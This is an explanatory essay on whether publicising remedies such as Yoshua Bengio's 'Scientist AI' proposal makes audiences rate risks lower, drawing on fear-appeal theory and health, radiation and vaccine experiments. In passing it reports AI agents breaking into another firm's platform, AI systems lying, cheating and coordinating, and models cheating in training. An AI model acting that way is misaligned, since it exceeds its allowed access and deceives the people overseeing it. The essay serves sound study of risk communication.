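# Does proposing solutions make audiences think a risk is smaller?

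## What exactly is being asked, and why could the answer go either way?

Risk communication is the practice of telling people about dangers, and the study of how they respond. Warnings usually come with advice. For example, a leaflet on skin cancer recommends sunscreen, and a report on climate change lists ways to cut emissions. Researchers in health, disaster and climate communication have argued for decades about whether such advice changes how serious the danger seems. It might make the danger look smaller, because people now know of a way to avoid it. It might also make the danger look bigger, because people may assume that nobody would work out how to prevent something that wasn't a real threat. The question has recently come up in artificial intelligence (AI), where many of the people who warn of catastrophe also work on methods to prevent it, and publicise the two together.

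In January 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) presented readers of the magazine Fortune with both a risk and a possible solution. It described the fears of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, his field's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. Bengio had warned for years that people could lose control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. He now sees a way to prevent this with "Scientist AI", a system that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own, so it has little reason to deceive anyone. Three years earlier Bengio had felt "desperate". His optimism had since risen "by a big margin", though he admitted that few others who worry about catastrophic AI risk share it.

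A reader new to the subject may well finish that article more worried than before, simply because they learned that loss of control is possible. To measure the effect of the proposed remedy, we need to compare that reader with a second one whose copy stopped at the warning.

Scientist AI is a proposal in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes misalignment as AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and on a World Economic Forum podcast he said that nobody yet knows how to make sure AIs follow instructions. An alignment proposal is a published plan or method for solving this problem. Such proposals now make the news. For example, Booth (2026), in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*, reported a change in training that discourages models from cheating.

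### Four things a remedy could change

Perceived risk is how likely and how severe a person believes a harm to be. In ordinary speech, people don't distinguish between two versions of it. *Conditional risk* is the risk a person expects if nobody does anything more about the danger. *Overall risk* is the risk they expect given the remedies they think people will use. Someone can consistently believe that uncontrolled AI would be very dangerous and that engineers will probably control it.

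Worry is a third aspect of risk perception. *Risk Perception and Protective Behaviors During the Rise of the COVID-19 Outbreak* distinguishes "risk as feelings", a fast, instinctive reaction to a threat, from "risk as analysis", which rests on deliberate reasoning. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% may worry more than someone who puts it at 50%.

Then there is support for action: backing a policy, or being willing to pay, sign, donate or change one's behaviour. This is what most people who issue warnings are after, and it need not follow the other three. Bengio is an example. Eight months after the hopeful interview, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he was calling for treaties and for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. (The case is not a clean one. In between, AI agents at the company OpenAI had broken into another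 firm's platform, so his estimate of the risk may have gone back up too.)

Survey questions often blur these differences. When asked "How dangerous is X?", respondents have to decide for themselves whether to count the remedies. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) point out in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* that two people can answer differently even if they agree that mobile-phone radiation is risky without precautions and that good precautions exist. One may answer "low" because they allow for the precautions, while the other answers "high" because they don't.

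AI surveys have the same problem. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard talk Soares gave on the case for AI as an extinction threat. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They had adapted the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which did not include that assumption. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the band around 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. Kestin and Soares accept that the added assumption may have raised estimates. The self-selected audience and two years of AI progress may have too, and no one can say how much of the gap each explains.

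Two experiments on phone radiation show how much the choice of question matters. Health authorities in several countries say there is no established harm from phones, but advise people who want less exposure to use a headset or keep calls short. Boehmert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,717 Australians to different versions of this advice, one of which explained why the precautions work. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 2,169 people in Germany and Greece, which compared basic information with the same text plus precautions. Both teams used scales from 1 to 7.

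| What readers rated | Boehmert and colleagues: precautions listed → effectiveness also explained | Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues: basic text → precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Danger if the user takes no precautions | 4.55 → 5.05 | 3.90 → 4.26 |
| Danger if the user takes precautions | 3.11 → 3.03 (no reliable change) | 3.05 → 3.14 (no reliable change) |
| Danger, precautions unspecified | 4.35 → 4.50 (no reliable change) | – |
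| Worry | – | 3.31 → 3.44 (no reliable change) |

A researcher who asked these same readers only the question in the first row would conclude that discussing solutions alarms people, while one who instead asked any of the other questions would conclude that it has no effect.

In the Australian study, the explanation persuaded people that precautions work, and the gap in perceived risk between using them and not using them grew from 1.44 points to 2.02. But the gap grew almost entirely because readers thought a careless user was in more danger, not because they thought a careful one was safer. The perceived danger to a careless user rose by about a third of a standard deviation (the usual spread of answers on a scale, which researchers use to compare effects across studies). Part of this increase may have nothing to do with remedies, because explaining why a headset helps meant telling readers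 that the phone itself is a larger source of exposure than the mast, which is alarming in itself.

Vaccination researchers have met a similar problem. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior*, pooled 34 studies and argued that poor measurement and analysis often make the link between perceived risk and behaviour look weak. This could happen if vaccinated people call a disease a small threat because of the vaccine. A survey that ignores this will seem to show that the people who fear the disease least are the ones who protect themselves.

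### Three kinds of belief in a remedy

People can hear of a remedy without believing in it, and the belief has separable parts. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the remedy works. *Self-efficacy* is the belief that you can carry it out yourself. In the German and Greek experiment, reading about precautions raised people's confidence that they could reduce their own exposure from 4.54 to 5.08. *Proxy efficacy* is the belief that someone else, such as a government or a laboratory, can and will carry out the remedy.

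Headsets call for response efficacy and self-efficacy, while alignment calls for response efficacy and proxy efficacy, since a magazine reader cannot train a Scientist AI. Self-efficacy matters for alignment only through indirect actions such as voting or donating. Goldman's article gives readers some reason to think that Bengio's method might work, but it also reports that most leading AI companies are heading the other way, building systems that act with ever more autonomy. A reader could reasonably come away with high response efficacy and low proxy efficacy.

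### Four routes from remedy to belief

The most familiar worry is *reassurance*. People hear that someone competent has a method, conclude that the problem is under control, and then rate the risk lower or lose interest in acting on it. Climate researchers call this moral hazard or risk compensation, and have looked for it mainly in experiments on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. People can be reassured even when no one has proposed a particular remedy. In an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) recalled telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find fixes in time. Relying on others in this way is called proxy efficacy, and Bengio now regards his thinking as motivated reasoning.

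*Alarm* works in the opposite direction. When the authorities take precautions, people may infer that there is something to be cautious about. Climate researchers call this effect a clarion call. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested this hypothesis against the idea that precautions build trust and so calm people down. They had 246 people in Austria read that existing limits on radiation from phones and masts protect the public. Those who also read about a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools, felt more threatened on average. The finding is less certain than it first looked, because Boehmert and colleagues, with a larger and more representative sample, found no reliable rise in perceived threat from adding precautions alone. Phone radiation is also an unusual case, because the audience has just heard that there is nothing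 to fear, and the precaution suggests otherwise. Someone who has just heard that AI might escape human control has less left to infer from the existence of a remedy.

A remedy may also bring *relief from helplessness*. People may cope with a danger that nobody can do anything about by not thinking about it, because thinking about it is unpleasant. If they have a remedy that works, they can take the danger seriously. This idea is central to the extended parallel process model, a theory of fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat to move people to act. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found the largest effects when messages raised perceived risk, response efficacy (the belief that the remedy works) and self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry it out) together. Those messages changed intentions by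 0.98 standard deviations and behavior by 0.45. These effects are large for this kind of research, but they come from messages that raised self-efficacy, which an alignment proposal has trouble offering the public.

The last route is *solution aversion*, psychologists' term for doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, describes three remedies and a drawback of each: slowing development could give China an advantage, regulation could hamper American companies, and tight restrictions on what AI systems may do make them less useful. Someone who hates the idea of a slowdown has a motive to find the danger overblown. On this account, the effect depends heavily on which remedy is proposed. A technical fix that requires nothing from the public should provoke little of this resistance, and might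 even make the risk easier to admit than a ban would.

Proposing solutions may affect an audience, or a single person, in several ways at once. An average change of zero could therefore mean that nobody reacted, or that some people became less worried and others more worried.

### When a smaller risk is the right answer

Some arithmetic helps to separate complacency from good sense. Take a listener who puts the conditional risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and has so far given no thought to remedies, so that the overall risk is 20% as well. The listener then hears of an alignment method, and judges that it would halve the risk and that there is a 40% chance that developers will use it. There is now a 40% chance of facing a 10% risk and a 60% chance of facing the original 20%. Overall risk comes to 4% plus 12%, or 16%. In general:

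overall risk = conditional risk × (1 − effectiveness × chance of use)

Effectiveness here is response efficacy expressed as a number, and chance of use is proxy efficacy. With these values the bracket equals 0.8.

The news could also alarm the listener, who might reason that serious people would not work so hard on a method unless the danger were worse than it had seemed. If the listener then raises the conditional estimate to 30%, overall risk becomes 30% × 0.8, or 24%, which is higher than the 20% before the listener heard of any remedy. Overall risk stays at 20% if the conditional estimate is 20% divided by 0.8, or 25%. It rises if the news pushes the conditional estimate above 25% and falls if the estimate stays below that.

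The break-even point depends on how likely developers are to adopt the method. If adoption were certain, the conditional estimate would have to double, to 40%, before the proposal made the risk seem larger overall. If the chance of adoption were only 10%, an estimate of much more than 21% would be enough. A proposal that nobody expects to be used does little to reassure people, so even slight alarm outweighs the reassurance.

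The listener's earlier assumptions also matter. Someone who, like the younger Bengio, had always supposed that others would solve the problem might have started out assuming a 60% chance that developers would use a method this good, which puts their estimate of the overall risk at 14%. Learning that the true chance is 40% raises that estimate to 16%, with no change in conditional risk.

The first listener is right to lower the estimate from 20% to 16%, because the listener thinks the remedy might work and developers might use it. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes lowering a risk from learning that it was already lower than people thought. Cutting emissions lowered the risk from climate change, while evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than people feared showed that the risk had been lower than they thought. A remedy mostly lowers the risk, and it gives no reason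 to lower one's estimate of the conditional risk unless the ease of finding it suggests that the problem was never that hard.

A lower overall risk also doesn't mean there is less reason to act. Before hearing of the method, the listener knew of nothing worth campaigning for. Now they can campaign for developers to adopt it, and ensuring adoption would cut the risk from 16% to 10%. Complacency would mean relying on the 40% chance of adoption while withdrawing the support it depends on. If enough listeners did that, and the chance of adoption fell to 10%, the overall risk would rise to 19% while they still believed it was 16%.

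## What do theories of fear appeals predict, and do health experiments agree?

The listener in the arithmetic above weighs new evidence calmly, but frightened people often don't. Researchers have studied how people respond to health warnings for about seventy years, and most of this work concerns fear appeals. A typical fear appeal tells the audience how bad a danger is and how likely it is to affect them, then recommends a way to avoid it. That recommendation is a remedy, and the experiments show fairly well how remedies affect people's intentions, but very few report how remedies affect perceived risk.

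### From drive theory to danger control

In the 1950s, Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley thought of fear as a drive, like hunger. In their view, a frightening message creates an unpleasant state, and people do whatever relieves it. They may take the recommended action, but they may also stop listening or decide that the speaker is exaggerating, which also relieves the fear. Janis and others concluded that a very frightening message could work less well than a moderately frightening one.

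Later data give this little support. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 articles on fear appeals. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, strong and moderate warnings worked about equally well. Moderate warnings did better by 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.34 in their favour to 0.24 against them.

Howard Leventhal argued in 1970 that a frightened person has two separate problems, the danger and the fear. *Danger control* means finding a way to avoid the harm, and *fear control* means getting rid of the feeling, which people can do without becoming any safer. For example, someone who finds a lump can control the danger by booking a doctor's appointment or control the fear by deciding not to think about it.

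Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975, focused more on reasoning than emotion. It proposed that people judge how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and whether the recommended action would prevent it, and that these judgements determine how motivated they are to protect themselves. In 1983 Rogers added self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out the action. The theory is better at explaining why people accept a warning than why they reject one.

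Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined these ideas in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Her extended parallel process model (EPPM) keeps Leventhal's two processes and uses Rogers's list of beliefs to predict which process will dominate.

### The EPPM step by step

In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) describes two judgements that people make when they hear a warning. They first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could happen to them. In Witte's model, people who find the threat trivial or irrelevant pay no further attention, so a remedy makes no difference to them. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American authorities advised 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded, because people assumed that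 their own homes had less radon than average and underestimated how harmful it was.

People who do feel threatened then judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If the message doesn't tell them, they rely on what they already believe. Those who think the action would work and that they can do it go into danger control, where they respond to the danger itself. Witte imagines a person who knows that they are at risk of skin cancer, believes that sunscreen prevents it, and plans to wear some at the beach. Those who think that the action is futile or beyond them go into fear control, where they respond to their fear instead, like the person who decides that it is too late for sunscreen and tries not to think about cancer. In both cases, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond.

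In fear control, people may avoid the subject, or feel that the speaker is manipulating them and lash out. They may also minimise the threat by denying that it is as bad as the message claims. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) still lists minimisation as a fear-control response. Minimisation matters most here because it lowers the person's perceived risk.

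Witte calls the moment when threat begins to outweigh efficacy the *critical point*. If a series of messages made the same danger look steadily worse, people with great confidence in the remedy would never reach the critical point, and each message would make them more willing to act. People with no confidence would reach it at once. Those with moderate confidence would become more willing to act for a while, then give up when the danger seemed insurmountable.

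### Scoring an audience

To find out which process dominates in an audience, Witte proposed a simple score:

score = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

A positive score predicts danger control and a negative one predicts fear control. In Witte's example, about AIDS and condoms, a person answers four questions about the threat and four about efficacy, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The first two rows below are Witte's, and the last two apply the same formula to other cases.

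| Person | Threat | Efficacy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened, no faith in condoms | 6 + 5 + 7 + 4 = 22 | 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7 | −15 |
| Equally frightened, trusts condoms | 6 + 5 + 7 + 4 = 22 | 6 + 5 + 7 + 5 = 23 | +1 |
| The first person, after talking themselves out of the threat | 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7 | +1 |
| Never worried, trusts condoms | 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 6 + 5 + 7 + 5 = 23 | +17 |

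The third row is a problem for using the score to study perceived risk, because a person who has successfully minimised a threat will rate it as small and so get the same score as someone who is frightened and taking precautions. The fourth row is also odd, because the formula gives its best score to a person who, according to the model, should do nothing. The score therefore makes sense only for people who admit to feeling threatened.

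Witte first converts both totals to standard scores, which measure how far each person is from the sample average, a step the worked example skips. The average score is then always zero, so roughly half of any group will usually come out negative, however hopeful or desperate the group is. In Witte's two pilot studies, in which students read an AIDS prevention message, 19 of 39 and 67 of 145 fell on the fear-control side. The score can identify the people who feel most helpless compared with their peers, but it can't show that a whole audience has slipped into denial.

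In the first pilot, students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms, but the difference in intentions was too small to rule out chance. Witte presented both pilots as illustrations and asked for further tests.

### What the model implies about remedies

In the EPPM's terms, a reader who learns that AI systems might escape human control, but not how this could be prevented, faces a high threat with low efficacy. One way to feel better is to decide that the warning is overblown. A credible remedy reduces the need to dismiss the warning, so it could sustain perceived risk.

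Having a remedy should sustain people's sense of conditional risk, the danger they would face without it. Someone with sunscreen still believes that unprotected skin is in danger, though their overall risk, which allows for the sunscreen, may well have gone down. The model is therefore consistent with the idea that remedies reassure people. It also gives a reason why people without a remedy might understate a danger when asked about it.

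Some researchers in the same field have assumed the opposite. Tannenbaum and colleagues quote an experiment by Siero and others (1984) on breast cancer. One message was meant to make the disease look severe and stressed that many women die of it. Another was meant to make it look less severe and explained that doctors can cure a number of cases if they find them early. Using news of a remedy this way was reasonable, because how bad a disease is depends partly on how treatable it is. But a researcher testing the EPPM could easily classify the same message as information about efficacy.

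The strong version of the implication is that a warning without a remedy backfires, leaving people less willing to act than if they had heard nothing. The weak version is that such a warning still works, but less well than one with a remedy. Health researchers have repeatedly tested both versions by measuring attitudes, intentions and behaviour. To test whether adding a remedy makes a risk seem smaller, they would have to give some people a warning alone and others the same warning with a remedy, then ask both groups how serious the threat is.

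### Experiments that varied the remedy

*Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* (2019) comes close to the ideal design for studying behaviour. College students read one of four messages about the flu vaccine, each high or low in threat and high or low in efficacy. The researchers measured attitudes and intentions straight afterwards, and behaviour 30 days later. In nearly seventy years of research, as few as six experiments had varied threat and efficacy independently, assigned people at random and measured their behaviour.

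As intended, students who read the high-threat text thought flu was more serious and more likely to affect them, and those who read the high-efficacy text had more faith in the vaccine and in their own ability to get it. The efficacy text also improved attitudes and strengthened intentions, but the threat text did neither. Neither text affected whether students got vaccinated. The EPPM predicts that efficacy matters more when the threat is high, but there was no sign of this.

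*Using efficacy cues in persuasive health communication* (Ort and Fahr, 2018) used the same two-by-two design with 447 adults, who read a mock website about Ebola vaccination. Promoting efficacy again worked better than emphasising the threat, and it led people towards danger control. Fear had a comparatively small effect on attitudes and intentions.

Neither abstract mentions the efficacy text raising or lowering perceived threat. Ort and Fahr do note that people seem to judge threat and efficacy independently, and that most earlier studies found no direct link between the two. If confidence in a vaccine made a disease seem much less threatening, such a link should have turned up.

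Gore and Bracken (2005), in *Testing the Theoretical Design of a Health Risk Message*, tried a more extreme contrast in a campaign about meningitis. Some students received a message with a strong threat and no efficacy information, and others received efficacy information with no threat. This is a good way to push people towards fear control or danger control, but it can't isolate a remedy's effect on perceived threat. If the second group found meningitis less threatening, that might be because they had read about a remedy or because they hadn't received the threat message.

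Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) ran the most direct test in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. They adapted a Red Cross online course on smoking, drinking, diet and exercise, and recruited people in Mexico and Chile who had at least one unhealthy habit. Of the 230 people in the final analysis, 79 saw only videos about the diseases these habits cause. Another 67 saw the videos, then learned that the diseases are preventable and got practical tips, such as how to do squats. The other 84 got the advice first, then the videos. Everyone then rated how serious the diseases were and how much at risk they felt.

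The researchers expected advice to reassure people, so that the group without it would feel more threatened. They found no reliable difference. The estimated effect of adding advice was about a tenth of a standard deviation more threat, well within the range of chance (p = 0.49). The order of the two parts made no difference, and intentions to change didn't reliably differ either.

The advice also failed to raise people's belief in the remedy. The average efficacy score was 17.55 out of 20, probably because most people already knew that exercise and vegetables are good for them. The study therefore shows how people respond to a remedy they already accept, but not how they respond to one that is new to them, as an alignment proposal would be to most of the public. The sample may also have been too small, according to the paper.

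The Australian mobile-phone experiment described earlier did strengthen people's belief in the remedy, and it also raised the perceived danger to a careless user, as the EPPM implies. But those readers had little fear to control.

### What the meta-analyses found

Four meta-analyses have tested whether fear appeals work better with efficacy information. They are by Witte and Allen (2000), Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013, *Threatening communication*), Tannenbaum and colleagues, and Bigsby and Albarracín (2022, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*). Bigsby and Albarracín separated self-efficacy from response efficacy most carefully, and also converted Witte and Allen's results into standard deviations.

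| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Result, in standard deviations | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | 8 to 24 studies per outcome | Response-efficacy statements: attitudes 0.28, intentions 0.34, behaviour 0.26. Self-efficacy statements: 0.23, 0.35, 0.25 | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently | Efficacy: 0.71 when threat was high, no effect when it was low. Threat: 0.31 when efficacy was high, no effect when it was low | Behaviour |
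| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Fear appeals with an efficacy statement: 0.43. Without: 0.21 | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Fear appeals with response-efficacy information: 0.35. Without: 0.18. With self-efficacy information: 0.29. Without: 0.31 | Intentions and behaviour |

None of the four used perceived threat as an outcome. They show that people are more willing to act on a warning when it comes with a remedy.

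They also count against the strong version of the EPPM's claim. Warnings without an efficacy statement moved people in the intended direction by 0.21 standard deviations, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. If most people who hear no remedy went into denial, that figure should be negative. One could object that people may already know the remedy even if the message doesn't mention it. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung, for example, already knows that the remedy is to stop smoking.

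In 17 of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons, the fear appeal cast doubt on the remedy, for example by pointing out that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. These messages still had a positive effect of 0.23. This is a small set of studies, and people could have followed the advice while privately playing down the threat. But the result gives little support to the objection that discouraging news about a remedy makes people reject a warning.

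Peters and colleagues found that threat and efficacy each worked only when the other was present. This looks like the best confirmation of the EPPM, but it comes from six studies, and the later flu experiment, which had the same kind of design, did not reproduce it. Results also vary widely between experiments. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, a fear appeal by Wong and Cappella (2009) had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81), as the model predicts. In an experiment by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), with only 40 people per comparison, the fear appeal had its largest effect with no efficacy message (1.42) and no effect with a message about self-efficacy alone (−0.11).

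For alignment, the most interesting finding is that telling people they can carry out a remedy themselves (self-efficacy) had no detectable effect beyond telling them that the remedy works (response efficacy). Alignment proposals include little that the public can do, but this is not a disadvantage if only response efficacy matters. Bigsby and Albarracín checked the finding in 15 papers that varied efficacy within the same experiment. Efficacy information had an effect of 0.73 when it covered only response efficacy and 0.81 when it also covered self-efficacy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

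This doesn't show that self-efficacy is unimportant. Only one experiment in the collection, Wurtele and Maddux's, varied self-efficacy on its own, and Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the self-efficacy messages may have been weaker. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, the meta-analysis from the previous section, sorted experiments by whether people's beliefs had changed. Self-efficacy seemed to matter there, since the effect was 0.38 where only belief in the remedy had risen and 0.98 where self-efficacy had risen too. Telling people that something is easy may do little to convince them that they can do it. And nearly everyone in these studies could use a condom or get a vaccination, so the messages didn't have to make up for a remedy outside the audience's control.

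There is less evidence on behaviour than on intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, found 54 articles, of which only one measured behaviour. That study compared a flipchart about tetanus with and without a fear appeal, and the same share of people got vaccinated with either version.

### Popova's objections

In 2012 Lucy Popova reviewed the research on the EPPM and found that none of its twelve propositions had unequivocal support. Researchers had never explicitly tested some of the propositions and had measured several of the model's concepts inconsistently. Popova also questioned some of the model's assumptions. The model adds its components together without much justification, is vague about thresholds and timing, and leaves out what the audience thought and felt before the message.

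The model's predictions about fear control had the weakest support. In *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, Roberto, Zhou and Lu report Popova's count of seven studies that tested whether fear causes defensive responses such as avoidance and denial. Two supported the prediction, two contradicted it and three had mixed results. This weakens the case for the model's implication that people without a remedy will minimise the threat, because that implication depends on fear control.

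Defenders of the model can reply that Maloney, Lapinski and Witte, in *Fear appeals and persuasion*, had already reviewed how well it fit the data and how researchers had adjusted it. Witte had also partly addressed the complaint about prior beliefs in 1995, since the score was meant to measure what an audience already believed before a campaign began.

Roberto and colleagues then ran a new test during the COVID-19 pandemic, surveying 164 American students in April 2020 and again in May. The predictions about danger control all held. Students who felt more threatened were more afraid. Those who were more afraid or had more faith in social distancing were more likely to intend to keep their distance, and those who intended to do so mostly did. The predictions about fear control failed again, because the more frightened students were *less* likely to tune out news of the virus. They suggest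 that there was so much news about the virus in April 2020 that nobody could easily avoid or dismiss it.

One of their results does support the idea that a remedy helps people take a threat seriously. Students who thought social distancing was easy and effective were less inclined to say the information online was exaggerated. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who take a virus seriously may become more willing to believe in the precautions. Moussaoui and colleagues found that people with more faith in a healthy lifestyle were less inclined to push the subject out of their minds but scored slightly higher on denial. The denial result is hard to interpret, because denial also went together with stronger intentions to change, and the researchers measured it with just two questions, and the answers to them didn't agree well.

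Moussaoui and colleagues conclude that defensive reactions may not always prevent change. Someone can call a warning exaggerated and still make an appointment. If so, the EPPM is wrong to treat danger control and fear control as alternatives, and a warning hasn't necessarily failed just because people rate the risk lower after seeing it.

### Remedies that other people carry out

A larger difficulty is that all these experiments concern actions the audience can take. The model does not include proxy efficacy, which a member of the public needs to find an alignment proposal reassuring. In this case, proxy efficacy means faith in AI developers and perhaps in the governments that regulate them.

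If one applies the model anyway, Witte's score can be negative even for a listener who is certain that an alignment method would work. This listener gives the method 7 on both questions about response efficacy but can't train an AI system, and so answers 1 on both questions about self-efficacy. The efficacy total is therefore 16, while the threat total can reach 28, and the score is negative whenever the threat total is above 16. Roberto and colleagues instead multiply the two kinds of efficacy, each on a scale from 1 to 5, which also gives this listener a low efficacy score, 5 out of a possible 25.

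Taken literally, the model predicts that even a perfect alignment method would leave most worried people in fear control. This is hard to believe, because airline passengers feel better about turbulence when they trust the pilot, even if they don't know how to fly.

One of Witte's own examples suggests that people also want to hear about remedies that other people carry out. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities tried to calm people by telling them that their local reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened, and 43% about measures to prevent accidents and about the effects of radiation. Witte reads this as a demand for efficacy, and recommends telling residents what to do in an emergency. But much of what residents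 asked about, such as preventing accidents, is the work of plant operators and governments. The poll doesn't show whether hearing about such measures makes people feel safer.

Health researchers have sometimes treated the belief that others will solve a problem as a defensive reaction. One statement Moussaoui and colleagues used to detect such reactions was that unhealthy habits may be risky "but the doctors will find a cure". For a smoker this is an excuse, because they could quit instead of waiting for a cure. When a member of the public thinks about AI, "the researchers will find a solution" may also be an excuse, and Bengio now thinks it was for him. But it may instead be a reasonable conclusion from news that researchers have found a promising method, and the questionnaire would count it as defensive either way.

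The model's definition of a good response also needs changing. Witte lists angry protest by people who live near a reactor as a form of fear control, because it is a reaction against whoever seems to be causing the threat. Someone who wants the public to pressure AI companies would call that kind of protest support for action.

One could try to make the EPPM apply to alignment by asking people to do something indirect, such as writing to a legislator. Response efficacy would then be the belief that letters influence legislators, and self-efficacy the belief that one can write a good letter. Fear appeals about collective problems do seem to achieve little. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, those on environmental and social topics changed intentions and behaviour by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for those about cancer. But fear appeals about dental hygiene did almost as badly,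 at 0.10, even though people can brush their own teeth, so the small difference that any one person can make to a collective problem may not explain the weak effect.

Even if people had a letter to write, the alignment proposal would play a different role from any remedy in the health experiments. A message that convinces people that sunscreen works gives them a reason to use it. News that a laboratory has a promising method could convince people that pressing for its adoption is worth the effort, or that the laboratory has the problem under control and doesn't need their help. The EPPM offers no way to predict which they will conclude.

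## When has news of a remedy or a protection made people less careful?

In most fear-appeal experiments, the remedy was something the audience had to do, so more faith in it made people more careful. But a remedy can also replace being careful. A smoker who hears about nicotine gum may use it to quit, or may keep smoking in the belief that quitting will be easy later. Some studies have found signs of this reassurance among consumers, Swedes waiting for a COVID-19 vaccine and people who live behind flood defences. Others have found little or none.

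### Remedies for sale

Advertisements for remedies are a useful contrast to health warnings because the companies that sell remedies have no need to frighten anyone. Bolton, Cohen and Bloom (2006), in *Does Marketing Products as Remedies Create "Get Out of Jail Free Cards"?*, studied advertisements for products and services that make a risk less likely or less severe, such as aids for quitting smoking and loans that combine a borrower's debts into one. The usual alternative is a message that just tells people not to smoke or overspend. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, the researchers distinguished smokers and debtors from people without these problems.

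The more of a problem people had, the more the remedy message made the risk seem smaller to them and strengthened their intention to take it. The advertisements therefore did the most harm to the people they were meant to help. Pharmaceutical Business Review reported that people who weren't attracted to the risky behaviour instead took the existence of a remedy as further evidence that the behaviour was dangerous.

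Bolton and colleagues think that a remedy makes a risk seem manageable, which makes people more willing to take that risk. Perceived risk and intentions did change in the directions this explanation requires. But the intention could also come first. Smokers who want to keep smoking may use the remedy as an excuse, then rate the risk lower to match their decision. Both measures would change together in either case, so the results don't show which changed first.

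In later work, Bolton compared drugs with dietary supplements. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people who took a drug for a condition such as high cholesterol tended to treat it as permission to eat badly, while people who took supplements did this much less. One possible reason is that people expect a drug to solve the problem by itself but see a supplement as one part of a healthy life.

### A vaccine a few weeks away

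Unlike nicotine gum, which shops already stock, a COVID-19 vaccine was not yet available to most people in December 2020, though they had good reason to expect one. Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipation of COVID-19 Vaccines Reduces Social Distancing*, surveyed 1,617 Swedes that month, just as Britain began vaccinating. Half of them read that some vaccines were more than 90% effective, that vaccination had begun in some countries and that the EU would probably approve a vaccine by the end of the month, and then answered questions about their own behaviour. The other half answered the questions before reading this information.

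Those who had already read the news scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an index of ten precautions, such as washing hands and keeping two metres from other people. They were also about 4 percentage points less likely to accept hypothetical government programmes that would keep them at home for several weeks. These are intentions, but in earlier research similar answers correlated with real behaviour, such as buying a mask.

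In theory, the news should have made people more careful. Without a vaccine, someone who skips a party in December may only postpone an infection until spring. If a vaccine is coming in March, three months of care could prevent the infection altogether. The vaccine lowered people's overall risk and made their precautions more worthwhile, yet they planned to take fewer. This is a clearer case of complacency than simply lowering one's estimate of a risk after good news.

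The result is harder to interpret because seven of the ten questions asked what people would do "looking ahead", with no end date. Some readers may have been picturing the months after their own vaccination. That can't fully explain the result, because willingness to self-isolate also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, on the other three questions, which asked what people would do in the next two weeks if they developed mild symptoms tomorrow. Hardly anyone in Sweden could have had the vaccine by then.

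The other problem is the order of the questions. People who read the news early also had to estimate when life would return to normal before they described their own behaviour, and the comparison group didn't. Thinking about the end of the pandemic might have made people less patient even without the vaccine news. Andersson and colleagues suggest that the news may have brought normal life to mind and made people impatient for it.

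They also suggest that good news lowers people's sense of danger by putting them in a good mood. The survey asked about worries only at the end, after everyone had read the news, so it can't show whether the news changed those worries. People did become more optimistic about life returning to normal by February, by 0.15 standard deviations, but their estimates of how many months the restrictions would last didn't reliably change.

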